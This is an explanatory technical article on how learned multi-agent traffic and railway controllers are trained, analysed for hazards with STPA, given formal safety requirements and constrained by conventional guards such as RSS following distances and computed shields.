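# Verifying, explaining and certifying learned multi-agent controllers in road and rail transport

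## Learned controllers that coordinate vehicles, trains and signals

A learned multi-agent controller is software that chooses actions for several vehicles, trains or road signs at once, using rules learned in training instead of written by a programmer. The rules are usually encoded in a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the outputs are useful. Researchers have built such controllers to set speed-limit signs on motorways, merge cars from ramps and dispatch trains. Most have run only in simulators, but one has set speed limits on an interstate highway near Nashville, Tennessee, since March 2024.

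Learned controllers are appealing because they can coordinate. Cars that make room for one another waste less road space, and a dispatching system that covers the whole network can hold one train to spare ten others a delay. But coordination makes safety harder to assess, because whether an action is safe for one vehicle depends on what the others do next. Two cars can each follow a rule that works well among human drivers and still collide with each other. Engineers who must show that such a system is safe enough, and regulators who must judge their evidence, therefore have to start with how these controllers are developed.

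### Agents, observations, policies and rewards

An agent is one decision-maker in the system, such as a car, a train or a speed-limit sign. At each step it receives an observation, which is the information its sensors and data links supply about its surroundings, and picks an action. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. The reward is a number, computed from a formula the designers wrote, that scores how well things are going. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses much the same definitions and notes that agents often have only a limited and imperfect view of their surroundings.

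Take two cars, one on the motorway and one on the ramp, that will reach the merging point at the same moment. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, built a simulator for this situation, with human-driven cars mixed in. Each automated car observes the relative position and speed of up to five vehicles within 150 metres. It has five actions: move left, move right, cruise, speed up and slow down. A conventional controller underneath turns the chosen action into steering and throttle. The reward adds up four terms:

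reward = w₁ × collision + w₂ × speed + w₃ × headway + w₄ × merging

The collision term is −1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. The speed term rises from 0 at 10 metres per second to 1 at 30. The headway term is the logarithm of the ratio of the gap ahead to the distance the car covers in 1.2 seconds, so it is zero at a gap of 1.2 seconds and about −0.7 at half that. The merging term penalises a car for staying on the ramp; on a 100-metre ramp it would be about −0.08 halfway along and −1 at the end. The w's are weights, and Chen and colleagues made the collision weight much larger than the rest.

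Even a large penalty weight does not rule out crashes. Training pushes the policy towards the highest average total reward, so it can in principle favour behaviour that causes a rare crash if that behaviour gains enough speed the rest of the time. This is one reason why engineers add separate safety functions around a learned controller.

The formula also has to reward cooperation. Suppose the motorway car slows from 25 to 20 metres per second to let the ramp car in. Its speed term falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so training it only on its own reward would discourage yielding. Chen and colleagues instead gave each car the average of its own reward and its neighbours' rewards. If both weights are 1 and the other terms are ignored, the motorway car loses 0.25 and the ramp car, no longer stuck at the end of the ramp, gains 1. The average rises by 0.375, so training now encourages the motorway car to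 yield.

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error procedure that turns such a reward into a policy. The simulator runs the same kind of scene many thousands of times. After each action the algorithm compares what followed with what usually follows from that situation, and it adjusts the weights of the network so that better-than-usual actions become more probable. A common form of the rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for several agents learning side by side, is

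∇J ≈ average of [ ∇ log π(a | o) × A ]

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy picks action a on observation o, A is the advantage (how much better than usual the result was), and ∇J is the direction in which to move the weights. The rule needs no model of why an action worked. It needs only a great many trials, which is why nearly all such training happens in simulation.

### Training several policies together

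Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains the policies of several agents together. In the simplest version, independent learning, each agent runs the procedure above for itself and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing as the other agents learn, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. For example, early in training the motorway car never brakes, so the ramp car learns to wait. Then the motorway car learns to yield, but the ramp car still waits, so both cars slow down and neither goes. If the ramp car now learns to push in, the motorway car may find that keeping its speed was better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the effects of non-stationarity, but notes that independent learning often works for simple cooperative tasks.

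One remedy is to train one policy at a time while freezing the others. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this avoids the shifting entirely but slows learning. Another remedy is to have a single central controller choose every agent's action. This also removes the shifting, but it creates a worse problem because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each car has five actions, two cars have 25 joint actions and ten cars have almost ten million. The central controller also needs fast, dependable communication with every vehicle whenever it operates.

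Most researchers therefore take a middle course called centralised training for decentralised execution, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes as the most common training scheme. During training, a second network called the critic receives information about the whole scene, including every agent's actions, and estimates how good the situation is. It can therefore distinguish a poor result caused by the ramp car's own actions from one caused by a change in the motorway car's behaviour. The policies receive only local observations, as they will on the road. After training, the engineers discard the critic and install the policies.

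The component with the overview is not deployed, which matters for safety. Each deployed policy acts on its own observations, so nothing checks the joint action before it happens unless someone adds another component. In Amato's notation, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If two cars at the merge each go with probability one half, both go a quarter of the time. They can do better only if their observations distinguish them, for example by showing which lane each is in.

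Agents often share a policy, which means that one set of weights serves them all. Experience from one agent improves the behaviour of all, and the number of agents can change without retraining. The Nashville speed-limit policy, for example, was trained with eight simulated signs and now runs 67 real controllers. But two agents with identical weights and identical observations have identical action probabilities, so designers need a way to break ties. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to add an index number to each agent's observation. The Nashville signs instead decide in a fixed order, and each receives the intended limit of the next sign downstream. Sharing weights also means that any flaw in them is present in every agent.

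Trying every policy to find the best is infeasible even in a toy version of the merge with five actions, ten possible observations and three time steps. Amato's formula for counting policies gives 5¹¹¹ for each car, and about 10¹⁵⁵ pairs. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and its worst cases take essentially doubly exponential effort to solve. Training finds policies that score well in the situations visited during training, but it does not prove that they are the best or that they behave sensibly anywhere else.

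### Three kinds of system

People use "multi-agent" loosely, and systems with quite different safety arguments end up under the same heading.

**Controllers trained to coordinate** learn together, with a reward that encourages them to take account of one another. This group includes the systems described so far, such as the Nashville signs, and much research on train dispatching. For instance, *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) uses MARL to reschedule trains in Flatland, an open-source railway simulator that divides the track into cells. Its method splits the task into deciding when trains depart and which way they go.

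**Fleets that share software** are not necessarily coordinated. A robotaxi company installs the same driving software in every car, but each car drives individually and treats all others, including those in its own fleet, as traffic. In a footnote, Albrecht and colleagues reserve the term multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) for learning policies for multiple agents, as opposed to learning one policy for an agent among others that nobody controls. Running the same software in many cars is not enough to meet that definition. The 100 automated cars that smoothed traffic waves near Nashville in November 2022 also seem to fall outside it, since the title of the paper on that trial, cited in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), describes the method as scaling up single-agent algorithms.

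**Planners above conventional signalling** propose actions that a separate safety system can refuse. *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Roets and colleagues, 2024) describes one such planner for German rail. Its designers trained it with MARL, using one neural network shared by all trains. Its training resembles that of the Nashville signs, but its output goes to a separate safety system.

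Evidence from one kind of system applies only partly to another. A fall in crashes under learned speed limits is evidence about signs that human drivers read and may ignore. Those drivers still steer and brake, so the fall provides little evidence about cars that do both themselves. Millions of robotaxi miles are evidence of how one automated car performs among mostly human drivers. If such cars come to dominate a street, they will mostly meet copies of themselves, which rarely happened during those miles. A planner's record depends on the signalling beneath it, so it does not support claims about a controller that has no such layer.

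Some lessons still apply. A defect in shared software can appear in every vehicle at once, whether or not the vehicles trained together. Updating some of the agents also changes the traffic that all the others face, so the non-stationarity found in training recurs in service.

### The layers of railway control

Understanding the German planner requires knowing about the signalling system beneath it. A train at speed usually needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so railways do not rely on drivers to spot other trains. Traditionally, they divide the line into block sections and admit one train to a block at a time. According to DLR, the German Aerospace Center, conventional equipment detects whether a block is occupied but not where in the block the train is. Fitting in more trains therefore means making the blocks smaller or finding a better way to locate trains.

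On top of this sit three layers with separate jobs. Suppose a freight train and a regional train approach the same junction.

Rail traffic management means deciding which train goes first, on which track and at what time. In Germany, thousands of dispatchers and signallers do this largely by hand for roughly 40,000 train runs a day. For example, a dispatcher might let a regional train through first and request a route for it.

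The interlocking then confirms that the track is clear, and moves and locks the points (the movable rails at the junction) before allowing the train to proceed. If the dispatcher also requests the crossing route for the freight train, the interlocking refuses, whether the request came from a tired person, a faulty program or a neural network.

In a train protection system, a train receives permission to move as far as a stated point, and an onboard computer calculates how fast it can go at each moment and still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer brakes. The European version is the European Train Control System (ETCS). *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) describes its planned third level, which replaces fixed blocks with a protected space that moves with each train, using positions the trains report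 by radio. This allows more trains on the line but makes the safety logic much harder to analyse, because it must handle continuous quantities such as braking curves.

A learned controller in the traffic management layer can still disrupt traffic. According to Schneider and colleagues, a wrong routing decision can cause congestion or a deadlock, in which trains block each other's way, much later and far from where the mistake occurred. The layers below guard against such a mistake causing a collision, but no lower layer would guard against a mistake by a neural network inside the interlocking.

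Roads have few comparable safeguards. The closest is in traffic lights, where many signal cabinets contain a monitor that forces the lights into a safe state if two conflicting directions show green. Motorway merges have no equivalent device to stop a vehicle from moving into an unsafe gap, so anyone who wants one has to build it.

### Reliability, safety and four kinds of assurance

Reliability is how dependably a system does its job, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A railway signal stuck at red is unreliable but safe for the trains it holds. The German planner completed 94% of simulated train runs on its larger test network. Trains that fail to complete a run are stuck, not wrecked, because preventing collisions is the interlocking's task. A 94% completion rate is encouraging for an early planner, but a 94% success rate at avoiding collisions would be unacceptable.

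A controller can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a speed-limit controller whose designers got the reward wrong might post 70 miles per hour in front of a queue every time. Stopping when in doubt, as trains do, is not always safe on the road, because a robotaxi that halts in a live lane may become a hazard.

Four more words name different things that an engineer can do about safety, and people often swap them.

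*Verification* means checking whether a system meets a stated requirement. For the merge, the requirement might be that two automated cars never come closer than two metres. One method is model checking, in which a program searches the possible behaviours of a mathematical model of the system for any that break the requirement. It can give a definite answer about the model, but not about the cars themselves.

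*Validation* asks whether the requirement and the model were the right ones. Two metres may be too little on ice. The model may assume that each car sees the other when in fact a lorry stands between them. Seisenberger and colleagues describe verification as trust reduction, because it makes trust in the real system depend largely on trust in the model, which somebody still has to justify.

*Explanation* can concern either the policy or the result of verifying it. An analyst may want to know why the ramp car pulled out. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that most trained multi-agent models are hard to interpret, and an account of one car's choice does not explain why the pair behaved as it did. An assessor may instead want to know why a verification tool reported success. Seisenberger and colleagues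 note that a model checker typically produces an example that engineers can replay when it finds a violation, but usually outputs only "yes" when it finds none. They propose that such tools also output a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a simpler program can check.

*Certification* is a human decision in which an authority or an independent assessor examines the evidence and accepts the system for a stated use. Verification and validation inform that decision, and explanation can help, but none of them replaces it. In 2022, Seisenberger and colleagues wrote that AI-based railway systems could not in general be certified under the CENELEC standards, the European norms that rail assessors rely on.

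### Where the systems stand in 2026

The systems below have reached very different stages. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Nashville signs, and *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) reports on the 100-car trial. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail-sector initiative developing the German planner, gives different start dates on two of its pages. *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System* says first use will begin in Stuttgart in 2029, while *Capacity & Traffic Management System (CTMS)* says 2030 at the latest. TU Dresden (2026) announced a January 2026 lecture by a Deutsche Bahn researcher on MARL as decision support for dispatching, which suggests a more modest near-term role than full automation.

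| System | Status | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit signs, Interstate 24, Nashville | In service since 8 March 2024 | 67 controllers with one shared policy; Zhang and colleagues described it as still running in 2025 |
| Robotaxi fleets | In service in several cities | Each car drives individually on software that the whole fleet shares |
| 100 automated cars, Interstate 24, Nashville | Trial, November 2022 | Cars smoothed stop-and-go waves on an open highway, as Piccoli reports |
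| German rail planner (CTMS) | Simulation | Plans above the interlocking; first use due in Stuttgart in 2029 or 2030 |
| Maze-Flatland train rescheduling | Simulation, 2026 | Separate learned levels for departures and routes, in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* |
| Motorway merging among human drivers | Simulation, 2021 | Cars with a shared policy make room for one another, in the work of Chen and colleagues |

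## Listing the hazards and writing the safety requirements

Before anyone can verify, test or approve a controller, someone has to write down what it must never do. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Many established methods focus on component failures. In fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start from an accident and work back through the failures that could produce it. This works well for a brake or a relay but less well for the motorway merge, because the ramp car and the motorway car can collide while every sensor, brake and line of code in both works as designed.

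The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that studying components one by one and then combining the results works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. Cars that react to one another violate all of these conditions. The handbook instead proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a loss of control over the whole system and so also covers unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others found, and many more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight.

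### The merge, step by step

STPA has four steps. Suppose an analyst applies them to the merge, with both cars running the same learned policy.

The analyst begins with the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people affected want to avoid. Here they could be death or injury (L-1), damage to vehicles (L-2) and a blocked road (L-3). Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough:

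- H-1: two moving vehicles in the same lane are less than two metres apart (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: a vehicle stands still at the end of the ramp or in a live lane (L-1, L-2, L-3)
- H-3: changes of speed grow from each car to the next (L-1, L-2, L-3)

"Brake failure" is one possible cause of H-1, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who writes it down at this stage tends to overlook the other causes. Negating each hazard gives a first safety constraint, such as "moving vehicles in the same lane must stay at least two metres apart".

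The second step is a diagram of what controls what. Each car's policy sends commands to the conventional controller that steers and brakes, and receives feedback from the sensors. The operator sits above both cars, can order them to stop, and installs new versions of the policy. In STPA each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of whatever it controls. This is hard to pin down in a neural network, because anything a trained policy has learned about how other cars behave is spread across its weights, whereas in conventional software a programmer can point to the variable that holds the other car's estimated speed. Even so, the diagram makes one weakness obvious: two controllers act on the same gap in the traffic, and neither has authority over the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers in this arrangement can come to rely on assumptions about each other's actions.

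In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. The handbook lists four ways and describes the list as provably complete. For the motorway car's action "slow down", the analyst might record the following entries.

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the action | The car keeps its speed while the ramp car moves into the space ahead | H-1 |
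| The controller gives the action | The car slows while a lorry follows closely behind | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car slows only after the ramp car has stopped at the end of the ramp | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car speeds up again before the ramp car has finished merging | H-1 |

Every entry includes a context, because slowing down is dangerous only in some situations. Inverting each entry gives a constraint, such as "the motorway car must not speed up again until the ramp car has merged".

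Each of these entries still covers only one car. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, extend the step to combinations of controllers' actions. If two controllers can each give or withhold two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check, plus eight cases in which one controller starts or ends an action before the other starts or ends its own. The merge is simpler if each car only chooses whether to go or yield.

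| | Ramp car goes | Ramp car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Motorway car goes** | Collision course (H-1) | Safe |
| **Motorway car yields** | Safe | Both cars stop (H-2) |

No single agent causes either hazard in this table. Going and yielding are each safe if the other car does the opposite, so a review of one car's policy could pass both actions. Ten controllers with two actions each, each of which can be taken or not, have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that automates part of the search.

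The last step looks for causes. For the case in which both cars go, the analyst might find these:

- The two cars' observations look alike, so the shared policy makes both equally likely to go.
- A lorry hides each car from the other.
- The operator has updated the motorway car but not the ramp car, whose policy learned alongside partners that yield.
- The motorway car's policy chooses to slow down, but the road is icy and the car does not slow.

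No component has failed in any of these cases, but each suggests a further requirement, such as a rule for breaking ties, a lower speed where the view is blocked, a ban on mixing software versions, or a longer gap in winter.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) applied the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same team had missed. The result is encouraging, but it is from one case, and the method's own developer did the work.

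### What analyses of cooperative driving found

A team at KTH in Stockholm used STPA on the software module that was to drive an electric research car and a Scania truck in a 2016 cooperative driving competition. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) report 98 unsafe control actions. In one, the module switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. A possible cause is that the radio link and the car's own sensors fail at the same time, so neither can correct the other.

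The search for causes was the hardest part. Oscarsson and colleagues compare it to a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of any more, so its completeness depended on who took part. The seven hazards they started from also concern one vehicle at a time: too little distance to something in front, behind or beside it, or accelerating or braking too hard. They do not include braking that grows stronger from vehicle to vehicle along a convoy. STPA can find such group hazards, but only if the analyst draws the system boundary around the whole group.

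Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021) compared the two boundaries directly in *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*. They studied platooning, in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow it closely and automatically. They used the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles written with single vehicles in mind. They ran it once for each vehicle and once for the whole platoon, then checked a prototype based on the Renault Twizy, a small electric two-seater, against the results.

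| | Each vehicle | Platoon as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Functions analysed | 9 | 6 |
| Hazards | 31 | 26 |
| Hazardous events (a hazard in a given driving mode and place) | 140 | 200 |
| Safety requirements | 16 | 15 |
| Requirements the prototype met | 3 | 3 |

Nearly half of the requirements came only from the platoon view. Kochanthara and colleagues use a simpler example, with one car following another, to show why a vehicle analysis misses such requirements. If the leader's acceleration sensor fails, it must not send a wrong value to the follower. The wrong value matters little to the leader, which has a human driver, but the follower acts on it and may crash.

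The two analyses produced no requirement in common, but this is less significant than it looks because the researchers had divided the description of platooning into a vehicle part and a cooperative part before they began. The prototype met few requirements partly because it was unfinished and built on a very basic car. Still, a team that stopped after the vehicle analysis would have missed 15 requirements, 12 of which the prototype did not meet.

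Neither study concerns a learned controller, so causes such as identical observations or mixed policy versions would add to those they found. ISO 26262 also has a gap. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) note in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that it deals with component failures, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with risks that arise when nothing has failed.

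Railways face the same question of boundaries as they move from fixed blocks to protected spaces that travel with each train. Seisenberger and colleagues call for safety requirements for the parts of such a system "both individually and as a whole". In 2022 they said the field still needed a complete model containing these requirements.

### Requirements for the agent, the group and the fleet

The hazards of a multi-agent system, and the requirements that address them, fall into three levels. Agent requirements cover what happens to one vehicle or train, such as a collision. Group requirements cover agents that interact at one place. Trains must not deadlock, waves of braking must not grow, and no train may wait forever. Fleet requirements cover all agents that run the same software, wherever they are, and the main one is that these agents must not all stop at once.

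Verification tools need these requirements in an unambiguous form, such as temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The limits in these examples are illustrative.

| Level | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The gap to the vehicle ahead is never less than two metres | G (gap ≥ 2) |
| Group | Whenever a train is held, it moves again within 30 minutes | G (held → F[0,30] moving) |
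| Fleet | Never more than 2% of the fleet is at an unplanned standstill | G (stopped ≤ 0.02) |

G means "always", so whatever follows it must be true at every moment. F means "at some later moment", and the numbers in square brackets set the earliest and latest time, here in minutes. The arrow means "if … then". The middle formula therefore means that whenever the train is held, it is moving at some moment within the next 30 minutes.

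The deadline makes the group requirement testable. Without it, the formula would require only that a held train eventually moves, and no log could show a violation because the train might still move after the log ends. The first and last formulas need no deadline because a single moment can violate them.

Safety requirements at different levels can conflict. A policy that never lets a car move satisfies the agent requirement. Two trains stopped face to face on a single track are also safe from collision, but they violate the group requirement. A rule that stops a vehicle whenever its software is uncertain looks prudent for one vehicle, but it may halt a whole city's fleet if a mobile network fails.

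Leveson and Thomas describe a real case of this kind, with no learning involved. A car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled every rental car on board, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device worked as designed, and a test of one car on dry land would have found nothing wrong.

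### String stability

The requirement that waves of braking must not grow has an exact form. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance gets no larger as it passes from each vehicle to the next. For small changes of speed, engineers write the condition as

|Γ(ω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω

where |Γ(ω)| is the size of a car's speed oscillation divided by that of the car ahead, when the car ahead speeds up and slows down at frequency ω. If the ratio exceeds 1 at any frequency, oscillations at that frequency grow along the line.

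Take a simple hand-written rule for following the car ahead:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here h is the time gap the car tries to keep, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to errors in distance and in speed. Working out Γ for this rule reduces the condition to

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5 (in units based on seconds), a time gap of one second makes the left side 1.2, so the line is unstable. The worst oscillation, with a period of about 25 seconds, grows by 6% per car, so a variation in speed of 2 kilometres per hour grows to more than 6 after 20 cars. With a gap of two seconds, the left side is 2.8 and the same oscillation shrinks to about a tenth of its size over 20 cars. A test with only two cars would probably pass the one-second gap, because each car follows its leader smoothly enough.

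A neural policy has no simple formula for string stability. Engineers can approximate the policy by a linear rule near one speed and check string stability there, but the result holds only for small disturbances. For hard braking, they have to simulate long lines of cars and compare the peak disturbance from car to car. Cars can collide even when the line is string stable, because a disturbance that never grows may still be larger than the gap between them.

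### How often a hazard may occur

"Never" is the right word in a formula, but hardware fails and sensors err, so an assessor also needs a number. Railways use the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate, per hour of operation, at which they accept a dangerous failure of a function. The rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), and the level determines how strict the development process must be. The railway signalling standard EN 50129 uses these bands:

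| Level | Dangerous failures per hour and function | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

These are rates for one copy of a function. If 1,000 trains each carry a function that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet will have one such failure about every 11 years on average. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses a different scale, from A to D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control it. Automated followers tend to rate poorly on controllability. In the platooning study, 17 of the 31 requirements received the strictest grade, D.

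Engineers have to divide a whole system's target among its functions. Suppose a railway accepts that trains will be given permission to enter occupied track at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A failure in locating the trains, checking for conflicts or transmitting the permission could cause this on its own. The three failure rates add up, so engineers might allot 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to locating the trains and 3 × 10⁻⁹ to each of the other two functions, which puts all three in SIL 4. The failures don't have to be independent for this to work, because any overlap can only make the true total lower than the sum.

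Now suppose a neural network does the conflict check. Nobody can show by trial runs that it errs less than 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, which is once in 38,000 years. Engineers therefore place a safety guard behind it, a conventional component that can refuse its output. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses three errors in a million, the combined rate is

10⁻³ × (3 × 10⁻⁶) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

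This multiplication assumes independence, meaning that the guard is no more likely to fail when the network errs than at other times. If a wrong position report affects both, the guard may miss almost every error of that kind, making the calculated rate far too low.

More fundamentally, Leveson and Thomas object that failure-rate calculations treat failures as random events, which suits hardware that wears out but not software. A trained policy network with fixed weights gives the same action probabilities every time it receives the same observation. Its rate of "one error in 1,000 hours" therefore depends largely on how often traffic creates situations the policy handles badly, and the rate can change as soon as the timetable does.

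### Why the reward is not the requirement

A high reward does not show that a controller is safe, even though designers choose the reward to express what they want. Training maximises the average reward, so a controller can score well and still violate a requirement such as G (gap ≥ 2), which must hold throughout every run.

Yielding at the merge reduces the motorway car's speed reward by 0.25 points. Suppose the collision weight is 200 and, for simplicity, nothing else changes. Keeping its speed then earns the car a higher average reward whenever doing so raises the probability of a crash by less than 0.25 / 200 = 0.00125, or one extra crash in 800 merges. To make training reject an extra risk of one in 100 million, the weight would have to be 25 million. Even that would not help much, because the simulator would almost never produce the crash the policy is supposed to learn from.

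Averaging across agents has a similar effect on the group requirements. A dispatching policy's reward might be the negative of the total delay across all trains. Holding one rural train for an hour to save ten others seven minutes each then cuts the total delay by ten minutes. If another ten trains arrive an hour later, holding the rural train again cuts the total again. The policy can score very well while one train never leaves, which the 30-minute limit forbids.

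Training also usually discounts future rewards, giving later ones less weight. With a discount of 1% per one-second step, an event ten minutes away counts for about 0.2% of its full value, so a deadlock that takes that long to form has almost no effect on whether the controller learns to avoid the action that caused it. Some requirements are missing from the reward altogether. The merging reward has no term for a wave that grows behind the cars, and a simulator that contains one stretch of motorway doesn't model a fleet that could come to a standstill.

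## Limiting the learned controller with conventional safety functions

Engineers usually let the learned controller propose an action, which a safety guard can then override. The guard is small enough for them to review line by line, and sometimes to prove correct, which is rarely practical for a large neural network. They can also retrain the network without repeating the review or proof, as long as the guard is unchanged and its assumptions still hold.

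Guards take three main forms.

| Form | When it acts | What it does | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | When the next learned action could leave no safe way out | Takes over the vehicle | A simple controller and the set of situations it can rescue |
| Bounding rule | At every step | Limits the action, for example by demanding a minimum of braking | A formula with worst-case values for other road users |
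| Shield | At every step | Blocks actions after which the requirement could no longer be kept | A formal model of the agents and their surroundings |

### Fallback controllers

A fallback has to take over while it can still succeed. Suppose the ramp car travels at 20 m/s, and its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² and stop before the ramp ends. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The car makes one decision per second, and 65 metres of ramp remain. If the policy cruises for another second, only 45 metres will remain, too few to stop. The guard therefore has to brake now, and the car stops 15 metres before the end. With 75 metres left, the policy could have kept control for another second.

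*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes an established version of this scheme. A program simulates one step of the learned policy, checks whether the fallback could still recover from the resulting situation, and runs the fallback instead if it could not. According to the paper, this assumes a deterministic environment, in which an action always has the same result. Human drivers can react differently to the same action, so on a real motorway the program would have to check every plausible reaction. A multi-agent version switches only some of the agents to their fallback, but it needs a central program to choose them.

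The ramp car's fallback avoids a collision (H-1 in the hazard analysis) by stopping the car at the end of the ramp, where a stationary vehicle is also a hazard (H-2). On the road, a fallback often replaces one hazard with a lesser one.

### A rule for the following distance

The best-known set of bounding rules for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following another car is based on a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can and the rear car is slow to react.

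During its response time ρ, the rear car may even be accelerating, at up to a. It covers v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v + a·ρ. It then brakes gently, at b_min, and needs another (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) to stop. Meanwhile the front car, travelling at v_f and braking at b_max, stops after v_f² / (2·b_max). The rear car must start at least the difference behind:

d_min = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

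If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Now let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking of 4 and hard braking of 8:

- the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 metres while responding
- it covers 31² / 8 ≈ 120.1 metres while braking
- the front car covers 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres

The minimum distance is therefore about 79 metres. While the gap is larger, the guard lets the policy choose any acceleration up to 2 m/s². Once the gap shrinks to the minimum, the guard replaces any command weaker than braking at 4 m/s². The calculation does not depend on the network's output, so it remains valid after retraining.

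The RSS following distance is safe only if other road users behave as the formula assumes. The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, its braking distance is zero and the rear car needs a gap of 135 metres. The formula also assumes that nobody cuts in. When a driver moves into the gap 30 metres ahead, the rear car must brake under RSS until it has restored the distance, but the other driver is responsible if the two collide first. A car that obeys the rule can therefore still be in a rear-end collision, although it should not cause one. The formula also requires the rear car to brake at 4 m/s², which may be impossible on ice.

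These assumptions also determine the road's capacity. With 79-metre gaps between five-metre cars, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 on a busy lane of human drivers. If every car could rely on all the others to brake at exactly 8 m/s², the minimum gap would fall to 19 metres and the lane could carry about 4,500 cars an hour. Coordination is meant to achieve gains like this, but the guard can allow the shorter gap only if the assumption is true. A car whose worn brakes deliver 6 m/s² would need 39 metres.

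### Computing a shield by hand

RSS covers one pair of cars and one manoeuvre. A shield can handle longer chains of consequences because a program computes it by working backwards from the states to avoid. For a small railway, one can do this computation on paper.

In this example, a single line has five blocks, numbered from west to east. Block 2 has a passing loop, so it has two tracks, 2a for the eastbound train and 2b for the westbound one. The eastbound train starts in block 1 and the westbound train in block 5, and neither can reverse. The interlocking handles one request at a time and lets a train move forward whenever the block ahead is empty.

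With both trains on the line, this leaves 18 reachable combinations of positions. Two of them are deadlocks, in which each train's next block contains the other train: eastbound in 3 with westbound in 4, and eastbound in 4 with westbound in 5. We mark these as lost, then mark any combination from which every possible move leads to a lost one. Only the combination with the eastbound train in 3 and the westbound in 5 meets this condition, because moving either train leads to one of the two deadlocks. Repeating this step marks no further combinations. The shield is the rule that blocks every move from an unmarked combination into a marked one.

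| Eastbound | Westbound | Moves the interlocking permits | Moves the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 5 | Eastbound to 3, westbound to 4 | Westbound to 4 |
| 2a | 4 | Eastbound to 3, westbound to 3 | Westbound to 3 |
| 2a | 3 | Westbound to 2b | Westbound to 2b |
| 2a | 2b | Eastbound to 3, westbound to 1 | Both |

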